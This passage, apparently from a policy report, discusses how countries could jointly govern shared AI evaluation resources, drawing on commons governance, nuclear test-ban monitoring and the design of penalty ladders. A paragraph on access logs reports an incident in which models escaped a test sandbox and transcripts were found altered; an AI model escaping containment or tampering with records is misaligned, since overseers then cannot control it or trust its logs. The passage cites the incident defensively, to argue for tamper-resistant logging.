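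African countries that use AI but have no institute could share a delegate in the Network, perhaps with Kenya serving first. A group of four or five countries that share some languages would work better than one for the whole continent. The group would need a written rotation, money for its own meetings and a rule that the delegate circulates documents before each decision. Otherwise Kenya might gain influence by speaking for the other countries while they have no say in its decisions.

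### Seats for civil society

Governments don't always speak for the people an AI system affects, especially when the government itself uses the system. Civil society organisations and companies have votes on the governing bodies of Gavi, which funds vaccines, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. At the GEF, civil society groups can attend and speak but not vote. The GEF Council spent almost $500,000 a year for five years to bring them to its meetings and to regional workshops.

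For AI evaluation, patients' groups or organisations of Kiswahili speakers could vote on which harms to test and how to mark answers. They would not need access to secret questions or dangerous material. The organisations should choose their own representatives for fixed terms, because a government that selects its critics can also replace them. Developers can explain how their models work and point out faulty questions, but they should not vote on tests of their own products.

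## Who should do the monitoring, and what can be done locally?

Once countries have agreed on votes, dues and shares of computing, they need to find out whether members keep to the agreement and whether the shared tests still work. Ostrom's fourth principle, under which monitors are users or answer to users, originally covered both tasks. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, she adopts a suggestion from Cox and colleagues to separate monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. AI evaluation adds a third thing to monitor, the AI systems in use in each country. Countries don't share these systems as they would a canal, but finding faults in them is a large part of the reason to share tests.

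### Three things to monitor

| What needs monitoring | Who is best placed to see it | Who has a reason to look away |
|---|---|---|
| Members' use of computing and secret questions | The host, which keeps the records, and members waiting for a turn | The host, if it takes more than its share |
| The condition of the tests | Developers, who know their training data, and native speakers, who can check the scoring | Developers whose models score well, and the institute that wrote the test |
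| AI systems in use | The hospitals, ministries and members of the public that deal with them | The government or company that bought the system |

A test can deteriorate in several ways. Its questions may leak, or models may improve until they all score close to 100% and the test no longer distinguishes between them. An automated scorer can also drift, meaning its verdicts gradually stop matching those of human reviewers, for example because its developer has updated the model behind it.

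The organizations that can spot a problem most easily often stand to lose by reporting it. A developer could search its own training data for leaked questions, but it would lose a good score if it found any. A ministry hears complaints about its welfare system first, but it also has to defend its decision to buy the system.

### Why monitoring was cheap in villages

Farmers who share a canal often take turns. The farmer whose turn is ending would like more time, and the next farmer, already waiting beside the canal, would like to start early. Ostrom (1990) explains that neither has to make any extra effort to stop the other from cheating. In the Philippines, nine irrigation associations that rebuild a dam together give each work team its own section, so every team can see how hard the others are working. In Alicante, Spain, the irrigators' organisation posted outside the tavern a list of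 who had received water and how much.

Some communities also hired guards. Spanish guards kept part of the fines they collected, and the farmers could dismiss them for slacking. The farmers still watched each other and the guards, so the system could survive a missed offence. Watching also showed each farmer whether the neighbours were following the rules.

Openness helps too. Trawick (2001), in *Successfully Governing the Commons*, found that equal treatment and transparency gave people in a Peruvian village a strong reason to follow the rules for sharing water. By contrast, rare inspections by outsiders may achieve little. In a Colombian experiment that Ostrom describes, people from ten villages decided how much to take from an imaginary forest. People in five villages could discuss their decisions, while those in the other five had an imposed limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection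 per round, and took more. The sample is small, but the result suggests that institutes should write their own monitoring rules.

These conditions hold fairly well for shared computing. An institute waiting for the machine will notice if the previous user runs over, and the host can publish everyone's hours each week, much like the list in Alicante.

They hold poorly for secret questions. A farmer who takes too much water leaves a dry field downstream, but an institute that leaves a test file on an open server may cause no visible damage until a new model appears months later. Villages sometimes watched much more closely where one breach could do serious harm. During a drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes, so all the adult men patrolled together every night. Institutes could similarly require two people from different countries to approve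 each use of the most sensitive questions.

Inequality among members is another difficulty. Ostrom notes that none of the successful groups in her cases had members who differed greatly in wealth, skills or knowledge. Kenya's institute may hesitate to report a partner whose computers it needs, and it can't dismiss that partner the way farmers could dismiss a guard. The members could instead jointly hire a small team of auditors and appoint the host for a limited term.

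### Ways to check the shared tests

An access log records who opened a file, when, and how much computing they used. It costs almost nothing to keep, but it does not show what people did with the questions after reading them, and the host could change it. Sending each entry to two other members immediately would make tampering harder. The model being tested is a newer threat to records. Angulo and colleagues discuss a July 2026 incident in which models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test, and investigators found altered transcripts. The host should therefore keep logs where the model cannot reach them.

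Evaluators can also mark each test file with a canary string, a sequence of characters that should not appear anywhere else. If a model can reproduce the string, the file was probably in its training data, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Giving each member's copy a different string might also show whose copy leaked. But anyone can copy the questions without the string, so a model that can't reproduce it may still have trained on them.

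Other methods check a model's behaviour for signs that it has seen a text before. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that these signs can be weak in modern models and that small changes in wording can change the result. Angulo and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot rule out leaks into a closed model's training data, so an honest report must often mark them as "unknown".

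A more practical method is to compare scores on old and new questions, as with the published and hidden parts of a test. If a model gets 84% on 400 old questions and 71% on 400 new ones, the gap is 13 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 questions in each set, the margin would be about 16 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

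The new questions might be harder. Evaluators can check this by giving both the old and new questions to an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If its score also falls by 13 points, difficulty is the likely explanation. They can also make new versions of old questions by changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant details. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing these changes before seeing any scores, then publishing the results for both versions.

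Repeating part of a test at a second institute can uncover software mistakes, missing answers and selective reporting. The second institute should choose which tasks to repeat, and both should agree in advance how large a difference in results matters, since an agent's performance varies between runs. They also need to test the same version of the model, which is easy to guarantee with downloadable weights but not with an online service.

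Using the same form will not by itself make different monitors' reports comparable. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders use a checklist to record what 29 documents disclosed about their evaluations. Median agreement across the checklist's items was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders mostly disagreed about when an item applied. Institutes would probably need to practise on the same cases before relying on each other's reports.

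### How many answers to mark again

Native speakers can check a member's scores by marking a random sample of the answers again. If 5% of the scores are wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen scores are all right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so marking 60 answers again finds at least one error about 95% of the time.

| Share of scores that are wrong | Answers needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
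|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Even a small institute has time to mark some answers again. If reviewing 312 Kiswahili answers takes ten days, as in the earlier example, marking 60 again takes about two.

Reviewers should sample each language separately. Suppose a test covers nine languages equally and the scorer marks 20% of the Kiswahili answers incorrectly but makes no other errors. Reviewers who checked 60 answers from the whole test would miss the problem about a quarter of the time, while those who checked 14 Kiswahili answers would find it 95% of the time.

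The sample is better for detecting a problem than for measuring its size. Three errors among 60 answers are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so the group would need to mark more answers before deciding how bad the problem is. Someone other than the member under review should draw the sample after that member has submitted its scores, and the new reviewers should not see the original verdicts. Tanzanians could check Kenya's Kiswahili scores, for example, though some disagreements would be about borderline answers rather than mistakes.

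### The nuclear test-ban system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because 44 listed states must all ratify it first, but the organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO, already coordinates a worldwide monitoring network. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, along with 16 laboratories. The full network spans 89 host countries. Its instruments detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. They detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

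Host states operate the stations, while the CTBTO certifies them, helps with repairs and trains local operators. The CTBTO analyses the stations' data in Vienna and sends the raw data and its analysis to the 187 states that have signed the treaty. Within hours of a suspected test, members learn its location, time, depth and magnitude, as CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes. Each government then judges for itself whether somebody has broken the treaty.

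Small countries gain access to evidence that they could not collect alone. The Comoros, with fewer than a million people, connected its national data centre to the network in 2025. Using the data takes skill, so CTBTO also provides software, equipment and training. Since 2022, its programme for countries without a working data centre has helped 17 of them set one up or revive one. Smaller states also help check the Vienna data centre. Experts nominated by Bolivia and Mauritania, for example, served on the six-person team that evaluated a large trial of the centre.

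The treaty requires each host to pay to run and maintain its auxiliary seismic stations, which supplement the main network, and many developing countries still find this difficult. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan provide support, and two Indonesian stations resumed operations in 2025. No member can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

AI institutes could share data as seismic monitoring stations do. Each could send its models' answers and scores to a shared archive for any member to check, withholding secret questions and dangerous material. An underground explosion shakes instruments in many countries, so a host cannot hide one by switching off its own station. But a leaked test or an unfair welfare system in Kenya produces no such signal in London, so somebody has to look for it in Kenya.

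### How measurement institutes check each other

National measurement institutes maintain their countries' standards for quantities such as mass and length. Foreign customers who buy precision parts need to trust the instruments that measured them. In 1999 the institutes began signing an arrangement to recognise each other's measurements. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates the arrangement, and its *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003) sets out the rules.

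The arrangement relies on comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object or matching standards. The organisers calculate a reference value, and each laboratory learns how far its result was from that value and how uncertain the difference is. For the kilogram comparison that started in 2024, BIPM lists only ten institutes, including its own. They measured kilogram standards by several independent methods and sent the standards to BIPM, which compared them under the same conditions.

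Top comparisons are normally for the most experienced laboratories. Regional comparisons are open to any member of a regional organisation with the right skills, and some laboratories take part in both, which links the results. Suppose a laboratory measured 20 micrograms above the reference value in the top comparison, and a smaller institute measured 30 micrograms above that laboratory in the regional one. The smaller institute is then about 50 micrograms above the reference value, with some added uncertainty from the link. Its result has the same official status as one from the top comparison.

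Institutes also declare what they can measure and how precisely. As BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) explains, experts from the institute's own region review the declaration, then experts from other regions, and a public database lists it once all of them approve. The regional organisation reviews each institute's quality system at least every five years, sometimes with a visit. In November 2026 the database contained 26,448 declarations, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. Some comparisons involve only two countries, such as Austria and Slovakia's comparison of 20-kilogram weights.

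A small institute can therefore earn recognition for the few things it does well. In a similar arrangement for AI, Kenya could become a recognised evaluator of fraud in Kiswahili without being able to run the largest models, though it still could not take part in the most demanding comparisons. Recognition would not force anyone to accept its results, because the measurement arrangement creates no legal obligations and does not necessarily cover a country's regulators.

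A model is also harder to compare than a kilogram, because developers update their models and the same model may answer differently each time. Institutes should therefore compare how they mark the same saved answers. Even careful reviewers may disagree about what counts as harmful in their countries. A database of AI evaluators would have to record those differences without treating them all as errors.

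### Dividing the work between levels

The nine Philippine associations look after their own canals and finances, while their federation decides when to rebuild the shared dam. Countries could divide AI monitoring in much the same way.

| Level | Use of shared resources | Condition of the tests | AI systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Control who has access and keep logs | Write fresh questions and check scores in local languages | Audit systems and collect complaints |
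| Regional | Check neighbours' logs | Compare scoring between countries that share a language | Lend specialists and keep copies of audit reports |
| Global | Publish each member's use and hire joint auditors | Look for leaks in new models and retire spoiled questions | Warn all countries about faults found in one |

The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) argues for a federated network in which regional groups would develop local expertise and contribute to international baselines, and everyone would report AI failures in a common format. It suggests building on existing bodies, such as the Smart Africa AI Council.

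Eswatini, a country of a little over a million people, shows how a small state might start. In 2025 the CTBTO installed equipment at Eswatini's national data centre for the nuclear test-ban system. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa launched a centre for AI safety and standards in October 2026. The centre plans to train auditors, regulators and standards officers, but its testing laboratory is still only a proposal. Eswatini could not easily staff national, regional and global bodies at once. A regional body would be most useful for work that its members cannot do alone, such as having speakers from another country check Kiswahili scores.

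### Skill, independence and local knowledge

Local monitors may reasonably be thought to lack the skill to audit complicated systems, but there are good examples of local work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used a published methodology to reconstruct a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and found bias and contaminated training data. Their own foundation has assessed thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and found risks worth fixing in every one. These assessments were fairly cheap and involved local experts, but because the foundation led them, they don't show that local institutes could have done the work alone.

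Political independence is harder to secure. The same foundation audited a Latin American government's system that covered 3.9 million children and predicted which of them were at risk. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. One of those institutions was an international funder, so involving outsiders does not guarantee publication. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International could not complete its audit of another system because it was denied access.

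A contract could set a publication date and require the auditor to give a regional body a copy of the report. Courts can obtain access that an auditor cannot. In Buenos Aires, a court-ordered examination found that officials had used a facial recognition system meant for finding listed fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

Central monitors have different weaknesses. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a health test written in English and translated into an Indian language may leave out questions about tuberculosis that people in India are likely to ask. It also describes Samiksha, an alternative set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers. The workers knew which terms people use and what makes health information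 hard for them to get.

General scores can also hide how a system performs in use. The child-welfare system scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of how well it ranked children by risk, but at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about a quarter of the children who were later separated from their families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report a similar problem with Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of its high-risk predictions were correct for men and 39% for women. The auditors found this in 2,874 records from one hospital. A foreign institute testing the model on general medical questions would not have had those records.

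But one hospital can't tell from its own records whether the fault lies in the model or in something particular to that hospital. Robot Laura was in use at 40 hospitals and clinics, so a national or regional body could repeat the calculation at several of them and warn the rest if it found the same gap.

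## What should happen when a member breaks the rules?

Monitoring will eventually catch a member breaking a rule it agreed to. No court or police force can make a government follow the rules of a shared test suite, and a government that dislikes a penalty can leave. The other members therefore need responses that protect the tests without driving out a partner that made an honest mistake.

### Five kinds of breach

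A member of an evaluation pool (a group of countries sharing test questions and computing) could break the pool's rules in at least five ways. Each could result from a mistake, a lack of resources or a deliberate decision.

| Breach | Mistake | Lack of means | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking test questions | An employee puts a file on an open server | The institute has nobody who can secure its server | Someone sells the questions |
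| Letting a national developer train on them | The developer collects a leaked copy with other web text | The institute cannot check what the developer does with files it receives | The institute hands over the questions to raise the developer's scores |
| Misreporting results | The analysis has a coding error | Too few native speakers check the scorer | The institute leaves out runs that embarrass its government |
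| Using more than the allotted runs | A job fails to stop | Staff lack the experience to estimate what a test will use | The institute runs jobs under another member's account |
| Not paying | A bank transfer goes astray | The currency collapses | The government withholds money to force a concession |

The response to a violation should depend on its cause. Fining an institute for poor security takes money it needs to fix its server, while free training does nothing about an official who sold test questions. Under the UN Charter, a country that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can let it vote if it could not pay for reasons beyond its control.

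Motives are hard to prove, so members would do better to look at conduct. An institute that reports its own leak within a day probably didn't intend it. One that deletes its logs, or makes the same mistake a third time after receiving help, deserves less trust.

Breaches also differ in whether anyone can undo them. The host can subtract extra runs from next month's share, and a late payer can add interest, but nobody can make a leaked question secret again. Some breaches need no penalty because the system can prevent them. For example, a shared computer can stop accepting a member's jobs once that member reaches its quota. Garrido-Merchán treats technical design as a tool of governance alongside written rules.

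### Why lasting institutions start gently

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom found that first penalties were surprisingly low in the long-lived villages she studied. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) adds that they were often too low to make cheating unprofitable. She thinks they worked mainly by giving people information. A farmer who pays a token fine for taking water learns that people are watching, so the neighbours probably can't get away with it either. The fine is embarrassing, but it also reassures the farmer, because most people will keep to a rule as long as most others do.

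A large fine may make an offender who was in unusual difficulty resentful and less willing to follow the rules later. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka secretly cut wood that the rules protected. Inspectors sympathized and expected the problem to pass, so they kept quiet, and the forest survived. Repeated offences were more dangerous, so communities could raise penalties step by step, up to banishment.

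*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) questions how common graduated penalties were. It draws on centuries of written rules from 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules came with a penalty, compared with 79% in England, where commoners had less control over their own rules. Graduated penalties were rare everywhere, at 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and zero in England.

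This counts against the claim that successful commons normally escalate their penalties, but less against the claim that they match the penalty to the offence, which is also part of Ostrom's principle. In Spain, 27% of penalties varied with the offender's status or with circumstances such as whether the offence took place at night. The study also covers only formal rules, so it misses the mildest first step, a quiet word from a neighbour, which archives don't record.

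The scales of rising penalties that Dutch commoners did write were short and practical. In Exel in 1621, anyone with too many sheep paid 6 stuivers per extra animal, then double that, then an amount to be decided. In Coevorden, an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder. After a warning, he had eight days to brand them or pay another daalder, and if he still refused, he lost the animals.

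### What experiments show

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could make agreements, groups whose members could fine each other, and groups that could do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the results, and those of a further experiment in which groups could set their own fines.

In each round, participants divided tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 cents per token and a shared one whose return fell when the group put in too much. The group earned most if everyone limited what they put into the shared investment, but each person could gain by putting in a little more. The table covers the version with 25 tokens per person, in which the temptation to do so was greatest.

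| What participants could do | Share of the maximum earned | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | No fines |
| Talk before every round | 62% | No fines |
| Fine each other without talking | 39% | The improvement disappears |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
| Set their own fines (four groups that agreed to) | 93% | Not given |
| Set their own fines (two groups that did not agree) | 56% | Not given |

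Players could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Many did, though a purely selfish player never would. They mostly fined those who had invested too much, but a few people who had been fined seem to have taken revenge on cautious players they suspected of having fined them. This is a reason for an evaluation pool to leave penalties to a panel rather than let each institute retaliate.

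The four groups that set their own fines broke their agreements 4% of the time, while the two that did not reach an agreement defected 42% of the time. Six groups is a very small sample, and the groups that agreed may have been more cooperative from the start.

Later experiments support communication more consistently than they support fines. In *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), participants collected tokens from a shared on-screen supply, and communication worked better than penalties. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that informal agreements alone worked much better than letting people punish each other, which raised neither cooperation nor the yield of the resource, with or without agreements.

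These experiments tested whether fines help, not whether they should escalate. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated penalties with strict ones and found that graduated penalties did better in the long term. They also found partial support for letting groups choose their penalties. A simulation by Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, also supports graduated penalties, which emerged when a computerised planner set the policy.

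The evidence for escalating penalties is therefore promising but limited, and the 2010 review of village studies adds only modest support. The participants in Ostrom's basic experiment were also equals, and none owned the shared resource or could leave and take half of it.

Better evidence supports having members help write the penalties. Ostrom describes an experiment in which an imposed scheme raised cooperation at first, but after it ended, the groups that had been under it cooperated less than groups that had never had it. In a study of 48 Indian irrigation systems, farmers maintained their canals worse where they thought a local elite had made the rules. If Britain and Singapore wrote the penalties and Kenya only received them, the ladder of penalties might fail even if each penalty was reasonable.

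### How large a penalty has to be

A member that weighs only gains and losses will obey a rule if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose that giving test questions to a national developer is worth 5 to a government. The penalty has to be above 25 if the other members detect this 20% of the time, but only above 10 if they detect it half the time.

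If the others can also cancel the gain whenever they catch the member, the required penalties fall to 20 and 5. They could do this by withdrawing the developer's inflated score and publicly explaining why, although they could not remove what the model had learned.

Better monitoring is often more realistic than harsher penalties, because a government can always leave. The pool can take away at most the benefits of membership and anything the government has paid in advance. If a breach is worth 5, the threat of losing membership can deter a small country that values it at 30, even when only 20% of breaches are detected. The same threat would not deter a large country that values membership at only 4, even with perfect detection.

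The group should set a very small penalty for a leak that a member reports promptly. By the same arithmetic, a member that hides a leak and faces a penalty of 25 with a 20% chance of detection expects to lose 5, so it has a reason to confess only if the penalty for confessing is less than 5. Prompt reporting is especially important because each day a leak goes unreported gives developers more time to collect the questions.

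### The cost of wrong accusations

Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose they have a 5% chance each year of wrongly flagging an honest member. If the first flag means expulsion, that member has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of being expelled within ten years. If expulsion follows only the third flag, the chance is about 1%.

Even if nobody cheated, the strict rule would expel an average of four in ten of the Network's members over a decade. But a more patient rule would also help members that do cheat, as the next table shows for a member that breaks the rules every year.

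| Expelled at | Honest member out within ten years | Cheat out within ten years, 20% detection | Cheat out within ten years, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Third flag | 1% | 32% | 95% |

If detection is poor, two-thirds of cheats would survive under the patient rule. A group that wants mild first penalties therefore has to spend more on monitoring, and it should be able to skip steps when there is strong evidence of serious intent. Old flags should also expire, because otherwise an honest member's chance of collecting three rises to 19% over thirty years.

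### A ladder for an evaluation pool

| Step | When to use it | What happens | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | First sign of a problem | The member sees the evidence and has two weeks to explain | A neutral specialist checks any disputed records |
| Help to comply | The member lacks money, staff or security | The pool lends a specialist or pays for repairs, with a deadline | A mediator can change the help or extend the deadline |
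| Closer checks | The problem returns or the deadline passes | Joint auditors review more logs and answers for six months | One outside reviewer can narrow or end the checks |
| Loss of sensitive access | A serious leak, or a risk the member hasn't fixed | The host runs secret tests for the member and returns only scores | A panel of three decides within two weeks |
| Loss of vote | Deliberate misreporting, or refusal to pay | The member can still speak, run open tests and see results | A panel of three decides within a month |
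| Suspension | Repeated deliberate breaches | The member keeps only what is public, and learns what it must do to return | The other members vote after a hearing |

Some emergencies can't wait for a notice and a reply. If secret questions appear online, the host should be able to immediately block the access of the institute suspected of leaking them. The block would be a precaution, not a finding of guilt, and would lapse after 30 days unless a panel renewed it. If the leak turns out to have come from a developer that received the questions during a test, the institute should get its access back with an apology.

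The order of the steps also limits the damage to everyone else. Suspending Kenya would deprive the other members of their Kiswahili reviewers and leave Kenyans with fewer tests of the systems they use. Removing access to secret files would protect the questions while letting the Kenyan institute continue most of its work. The ladder excludes cash fines because $10,000 would be negligible for the United States but could pay for months of reviewing in Nairobi.

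Many disputes will be about what a rule means. Ostrom gives the example of a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals. An irrigator could send a small child, or an adult who goes home after four hours, and claim to have complied. Institutes sharing 1,000 runs could similarly argue over whether a crashed run counts, or whether repeating a test eight times uses one run or eight.

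Such disputes need a quick ruling, announced to all members, so that the same dispute does not come back. An appeal should need only a few pages and a video call. Each side could choose one panel member from a list of specialists agreed in advance, and those two could choose the third. The pool should pay for an adviser if the member has no lawyer to spare, because only rich members could afford an appeal that costs $50,000.

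### The Montreal Protocol's patience

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals has a procedure much like the lower half of this ladder. Other countries or the treaty's secretariat can raise a case, and a country can report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts. A committee of ten countries, two from each of five regions, looks for a friendly solution and advises the meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding.

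Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it announced it could not stop producing CFCs, a group of these chemicals, by the 1996 deadline. The parties tied financial help to Russia's progress and restricted its exports of the chemicals, over Russian objections. The GEF and individual governments paid for much of the work, and Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, about five years late. The collapse of Russian industry had probably made closure easier, but a quick expulsion would have left the factories running outside the treaty.

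This approach depends on having something to offer members. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to comply, so the threat of losing that money is credible. An evaluation pool with no budget might have no help to give at the second step of the ladder.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, relies much more on publicity. It evaluates countries and normally gives those with serious weaknesses a year to improve. If they make too little progress, it can put them on its "grey list" with a public action plan. It keeps a "black list" for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

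Banks and investors become more careful with countries on FATF's grey list, which may be expensive for those countries even though FATF does not fine them. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect on international bank payments, with up to 10% fewer reaching listed countries.

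Both estimates are uncertain, because a country's problems may frighten investors before FATF lists it. The pressure does seem to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing.

The burden is heaviest for countries with few investigators and regulators, which also have the most to fix. FATF conceded part of this point in 2024. It now gives the least developed countries two years to improve instead of one, and normally leaves them off its priority list for review unless they pose a significant risk. Earlier that year, FATF had added Kenya, which is not one of the least developed countries, to its grey list.

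FATF does list some rich countries, such as Iceland, which spent a year on the grey list from 2019. But the United States stayed off the list in 2016 despite receiving the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, because its overall results were good enough. That may have been correct under FATF's criteria, but it still looks unfair to a small country that loses investment over weaknesses that matter less to the world's financial system.

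Publicity could do disproportionate harm in AI evaluation too. If the Network announced that Kenya had leaked a test, developers might refuse to work with its institute for years, even if the cause was one badly configured server. The early steps should therefore stay private. Members should publish a finding when a breach has made published results unreliable, or when a member refuses to fix the problem.

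### When the largest member breaks the rules

The hardest objection to any ladder of penalties is that a pool cannot punish the member that supplies most of its computing. If country A provides 70%, suspending it would deprive the others of most of the computing they joined to use, while A could carry on alone with its own machines. Every member knows this, so the threat of suspension isn't credible. A ladder that works only on small members such as Kenya may be worse than no ladder at all.

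The objection has plenty of support in international history. By 1964 the Soviet Union had refused to pay for UN peacekeeping for so long that it should have lost its vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly avoided almost all formal votes that session so it wouldn't have to apply the rule, then gave up trying to enforce it. Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. But with around 100,000 people, the country had little to retaliate with, and the dispute was still unresolved more than a decade later.

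Automatic rules work somewhat better, because no member has to be willing to start a vote. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in 2011, when it provided 22% of the budget. It lost its vote in 2013 like any other country in arrears, but this didn't change the American decision. UNESCO had to manage without the money, and the United States resumed payments only when it rejoined in 2023.

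A pool can also choose penalties that do little harm to its other members. It could bar A from leading the next joint test, publish the finding against A, or stop accepting A's scores unless a second institute checks them. In the earlier example of five countries with weighted votes, A holds 50 of the 100 votes and can block anything. If A lost its votes for a year, the other four could decide the scoring rules without it. A might withdraw its computers in response, so the pool should rent some capacity elsewhere or obtain A's share a year in advance.

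Requiring a deposit in advance also raises the largest penalty available. Membership was worth 4 to the large country in the earlier calculation, too little to deter a breach worth 5. If that country had also paid a forfeitable deposit of 10, it would have 14 to lose, and a chance of detection above 36% would be enough to deter it. The deposit should be in proportion to dues, since a flat 10 might keep Kenya out. Large countries will agree to this most readily at the start, before anyone knows who will be accused.

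Publicly exposing a violation is sometimes enough to make a powerful country comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned, were rising again, and in 2019 a second team traced about half of the increase to eastern China. China stepped up inspections and enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply, though the parties imposed no formal penalty. But the evidence came from air measurements that China did not control, whereas a country that hosts an evaluation pool may hold all the records of its own misconduct.

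For this reason, the host should accept stricter rules than ordinary members. Among Dutch commoners in Raalterwoold in 1704, sworn officials who failed to report an offence owed four times the offender's fine. A host that concealed a leak could likewise forfeit its deposit at once, without the warnings a small institute would get.

None of this helps much if A needs nothing from the others, has paid no deposit and does not care about its reputation. The smaller members' only option is then to leave together and continue with less computing power. Whether they can take their secret questions with them depends on who owns the questions under the agreement.

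## What should countries receive for what they contribute?

A small country that leaves a pool can take its test questions with it only if the agreement lets it keep ownership. Ownership is one part of benefit-sharing, the rules that return results, access, money or skills to those who contributed to a shared resource. Governments have negotiated such rules for decades, mostly for viruses and seeds. One arrangement has collected about $350 million from companies, and another about $10,000.

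### What countries supply and what they can get back

| Contribution | Why others need it | A fitting return |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and translations in a language | Few outsiders can write or check them | The right to rerun the questions on any model the group tests, with access to that model |
| Annotation | Human verdicts are the standard for checking automated scorers | Pay, credit as authors and training in how to run tests |
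| Tasks based on local risks | Outsiders may not know that the risk exists | Results before publication and a say in the scoring |
| Incident reports | They are often the first sign that a system fails in use | A reply from the developer and a fix |
| Data, such as hospital records | Real cases reveal faults that invented ones miss | Money or computing time, and the right to withdraw the data |

Credit is the easiest return to give and the easiest to overrate. Adan and colleagues record co-authorship separately from independence because a credited contributor may still be unable to run a test. Kenya's researchers, for example, are co-authors of the report on the July 2025 joint test.

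Computing time is worth more to many contributors. Adan and colleagues cite a UN figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. They also cite research showing that speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for the same useful output from a model, and that exchange rates add to the cost because providers charge in dollars. A group should therefore promise a set number of completed test runs instead of a sum in credits. A $1,000 credit might pay for ten runs in English but only five in a language that needs twice as many tokens.

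Some benefits should be open to everyone. If Kenya discovers that a model helps people commit mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili and the developer fixes it, Tanzanians are safer too. Reserving the fix for Kenyans would be pointless and cruel. Warnings and published results should also be open to everyone.

If every benefit were open to all countries, Tanzania could leave all the work to Kenya. Contributors therefore need something extra. Computing hours and training places are suitable because they are scarce anyway. Early results and the right to rerun a test cost little to provide, but reserving them for contributors gives other countries a reason to contribute. Countries too poor to do so would still get the open benefits.

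### Indonesia's influenza samples

By the end of 2006, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Governments sent virus samples free to a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. The laboratories tracked how the virus was changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies.

Indonesia learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, which the network had passed on without Indonesia's consent. Indonesians were unlikely to get much of the vaccine, because the world's factories could make far too little for everyone and rich countries could pay more and order first. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples.

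Scientists objected that this endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because outsiders could no longer see whether the virus was becoming easier to catch. They had a point, but so did Indonesia, which had been supplying virus samples for vaccines it could not afford. The WHO's members agreed in May 2007 to negotiate new rules, and four years later they unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework.

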